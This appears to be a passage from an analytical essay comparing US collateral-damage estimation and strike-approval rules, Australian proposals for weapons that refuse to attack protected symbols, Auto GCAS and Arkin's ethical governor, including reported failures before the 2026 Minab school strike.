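The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for military lawyers, illustrates this level with a bridge near a football stadium, a restaurant and a garage. Suppose a bomb aimed at the bridge would affect 3,000 square metres of the stadium, with a casualty factor of 0.25. If the population table gives 0.02 people per square metre by day and 0.001 by night, the estimate is 15 casualties by day and less than one by night. These figures are invented, but they show why the hour of an attack can matter as much as the choice of bomb. The estimate could also be badly wrong if nobody told the analyst about a match.

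### Who approves a strike

The rules of engagement for each operation determine which commander may approve which strikes. For years they could also include a "noncombatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian casualties above which an attack needed a higher official's approval. According to the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, that official had to be the president or the defence secretary. In the bridge example, a cutoff of 10 would have let a local commander approve the night attack but not the daytime one.

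The cutoff was the closest this system came to having a numerical limit that could stop a strike. The Pentagon dropped it from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, objected that without it there was no "forcing mechanism" to make commanders discuss civilian deaths. The Pentagon defended its estimates as rigorous.

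Like any cap on expected deaths, the cutoff couldn't show that a strike was proportionate, but it was easy to check and a program could have applied it.

Political leaders can loosen the approval rules without changing the software. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security staff said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. A strike estimated to cause 15 casualties would still have the same estimate, but a more junior officer might be able to accept it.

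### Advice that commanders can set aside

The estimation software draws hazard areas and does arithmetic, which a trained analyst can also do from printed tables. It doesn't control the weapon. In their 2015 rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against using the method as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and they don't let it limit self-defence. France's joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) likewise describes collateral-damage estimation as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

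Armed forces accepted the method despite large gaps, most of which the 2015 rules acknowledge. It assumes that weapons work properly and leaves out secondary explosions, such as fuel or ammunition going off after a strike. It also doesn't count people who walk or drive past, so it would probably miss a taxi that pulled up beside Arkin's convoy after the analysis. Tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft guns don't need an estimate.

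According to the rules, most incidents of collateral damage also come from misidentified targets, and someone else identifies the target before the estimate begins. Sharkey similarly criticized the governor for relying on other systems to identify targets. Doubts about perception therefore can't be the whole reason that no force adopted the governor, because commanders have accepted software that raises similar doubts but leaves the decision to them.

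The Pentagon also adopted the method without anyone having to show that its estimates matched the real casualties. More than a decade later, Defense Daily quoted a call for the Pentagon to compare the two and recalibrate the method. Overestimates would make commanders give up lawful attacks unnecessarily, and underestimates would get civilians killed. The military can easily check whether its analysts followed the procedure, but it needs investigators to find out how many people died.

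Reports about the Minab school strike in February 2026 illustrate the risk of software that can warn but not block. According to a CNN report summarised by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets included alerts that old intelligence needed checking, but senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. In Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" as the military hurried to build its target lists, and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

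If this account is accurate, the software flagged outdated records but could not make anyone recheck them. A program that kept those records off the strike list would have forced commanders to either recheck the site or override the block. The commanders were in a hurry and might have overridden it, but someone would have had to take responsibility for that particular record, which is harder to do without thinking than ignoring one alert among many.

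Under the 2015 rules, the images used for an estimate were supposed to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. The Pentagon has since replaced those rules with a classified version, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit still applied in 2026.

### Australia's narrower proposal

Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed weapons that won't strike protected people and symbols, such as a medic or a red cross on a roof. Their design would block far fewer attacks than Arkin's governor. Galliott and two co-authors develop the idea as "minimally just AI", which aims to prevent only the most obvious violations (Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*). They would train weapons to recognise symbols such as the blue shield that marks cultural property.

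Galliott and colleagues also want weapons to fail safely, and cite a 2007 accident in which an Oerlikon gun malfunctioned and fired on friendly troops. Their proposals include cutting the fire control off from the rest of the weapon, shutting the weapon down when it detects a known fault, and stopping any action against a protected symbol. An engineer or a programme manager may find this last measure, an ethical block, easier to accept when it is listed with ordinary safety features.

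A block on symbols is simpler than a full governor because the symbols are standard and designed to be recognised, and because the block doesn't have to weigh lives against military advantage. But it protects only people and places that display a symbol, so it wouldn't help passengers in a taxi or children in an unmarked school.

The software's narrow scope also makes its mistakes more noticeable. In the earlier hypothetical, a weapon proposes 1,000 shots, 20 of them unlawful. If two of those 20 are aimed at something with a protective symbol, software that catches both and wrongly stops only one lawful shot in 1,000 would block about three shots, one of them by mistake. The other 18 unlawful shots would still go ahead. A force might accept that because a single mistaken refusal does little harm, but nobody could advertise the weapon as ethical.

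In two other Australian efforts, people still make the decision. The defence department published a method for ethical AI, which guides those who design and buy systems but doesn't run on a weapon. Athena AI is a targeting aid, so it is more like American estimation software than the governor. No Australian weapon in service is known to refuse by itself to attack a protected symbol.

### Comparison with the governor

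| | Auto GCAS | US no-strike lists and estimates | Australian projects | Ethical governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The pilot, and the Air Force, which keeps the jet | Civilians, and commanders who avoid a disastrous strike | Mainly people and sites with protective symbols | Civilians, and operators who avoid a terrible mistake |
| Was there a requirement? | Yes, with rules on when the system may act | Yes, in orders from the Joint Chiefs | None known for a weapon that refuses | None known |
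| How was success measured? | Crashes avoided | Mostly whether staff followed the procedure | No agreed measure known | Intended answers in simulations |
| Who can override? | The pilot | Commanders, sometimes only very senior ones | Not settled for a weapon that refuses | One person can stop a shot, but forcing one takes two |
| Who paid? | Mainly government, with the jet's manufacturer as a partner | The military, through permanent organisations | The defence department, for its own method | The Army, through a three-year research grant |

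The first row probably explains the most, because neither of the American systems that reached units overrules one person to protect another. Auto GCAS overrides a pilot to save that pilot, who will be grateful afterwards. The American estimates protect strangers but leave the commander free to attack. The governor overrides a crew to protect strangers, and the crew may believe that the shot was necessary.

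Both American systems had requirements, which fits the earlier evidence that software rarely reaches a weapon unless a customer has asked for it. But a requirement is partly a sign that somebody already wanted the software. If someone had written one for the governor in 2009, a programme office would have had to deal with it, but crews might still have left it switched off.

The speed of an override may matter more to adoption than whether one exists. The governor also had an override but was not adopted. An F-16 pilot can override the software alone and at once, whereas Arkin's group deliberately made it slow to force a shot the governor had blocked.

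The difference in funding also extends to maintenance. The estimates depend on weapon data, population tables and trained analysts, and the Pentagon has assigned each to a permanent organisation. One joint group updates the weapon data, Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces the population tables, and a military school trains the analysts in a 40-hour course. When Arkin's grant ended, nobody had the job of keeping a governor's rules up to date.

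Two cases are a small sample, though, and both are included here because they succeeded. Other safety systems may have had a requirement, a patient sponsor and an obvious benefit to the user, and still have failed. The estimates also differ somewhat from the governor, because they began as a staff procedure and software was added later to speed it up.

A crash is also much easier to define than an unlawful attack. Investigators can work out from an F-16's recorded path whether it was about to hit the ground, but lawyers can disagree about whether a bombing was lawful. Auto GCAS can also avoid needless interventions by waiting until the last moment. A drone that waits may get a better look at its target, but it still has to judge how many deaths the attack would justify. Enemies can also learn how ethical-control software works and move to exploit it, a problem Auto GCAS doesn't face with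 terrain.

The comparison is fairer for simple blocks than for a complete governor. For moving targets, the 2015 rules let analysts draw the hazard radius around protected buildings along the expected route instead of around the target, which produces a map of places where a strike would need further analysis or more senior approval. A drone could enforce that map with little more than its own position and the target's. The block would only carry out a check that American commanders already have to make. It would still not account for the taxi, and someone would have to add any new school to the map before takeoff.
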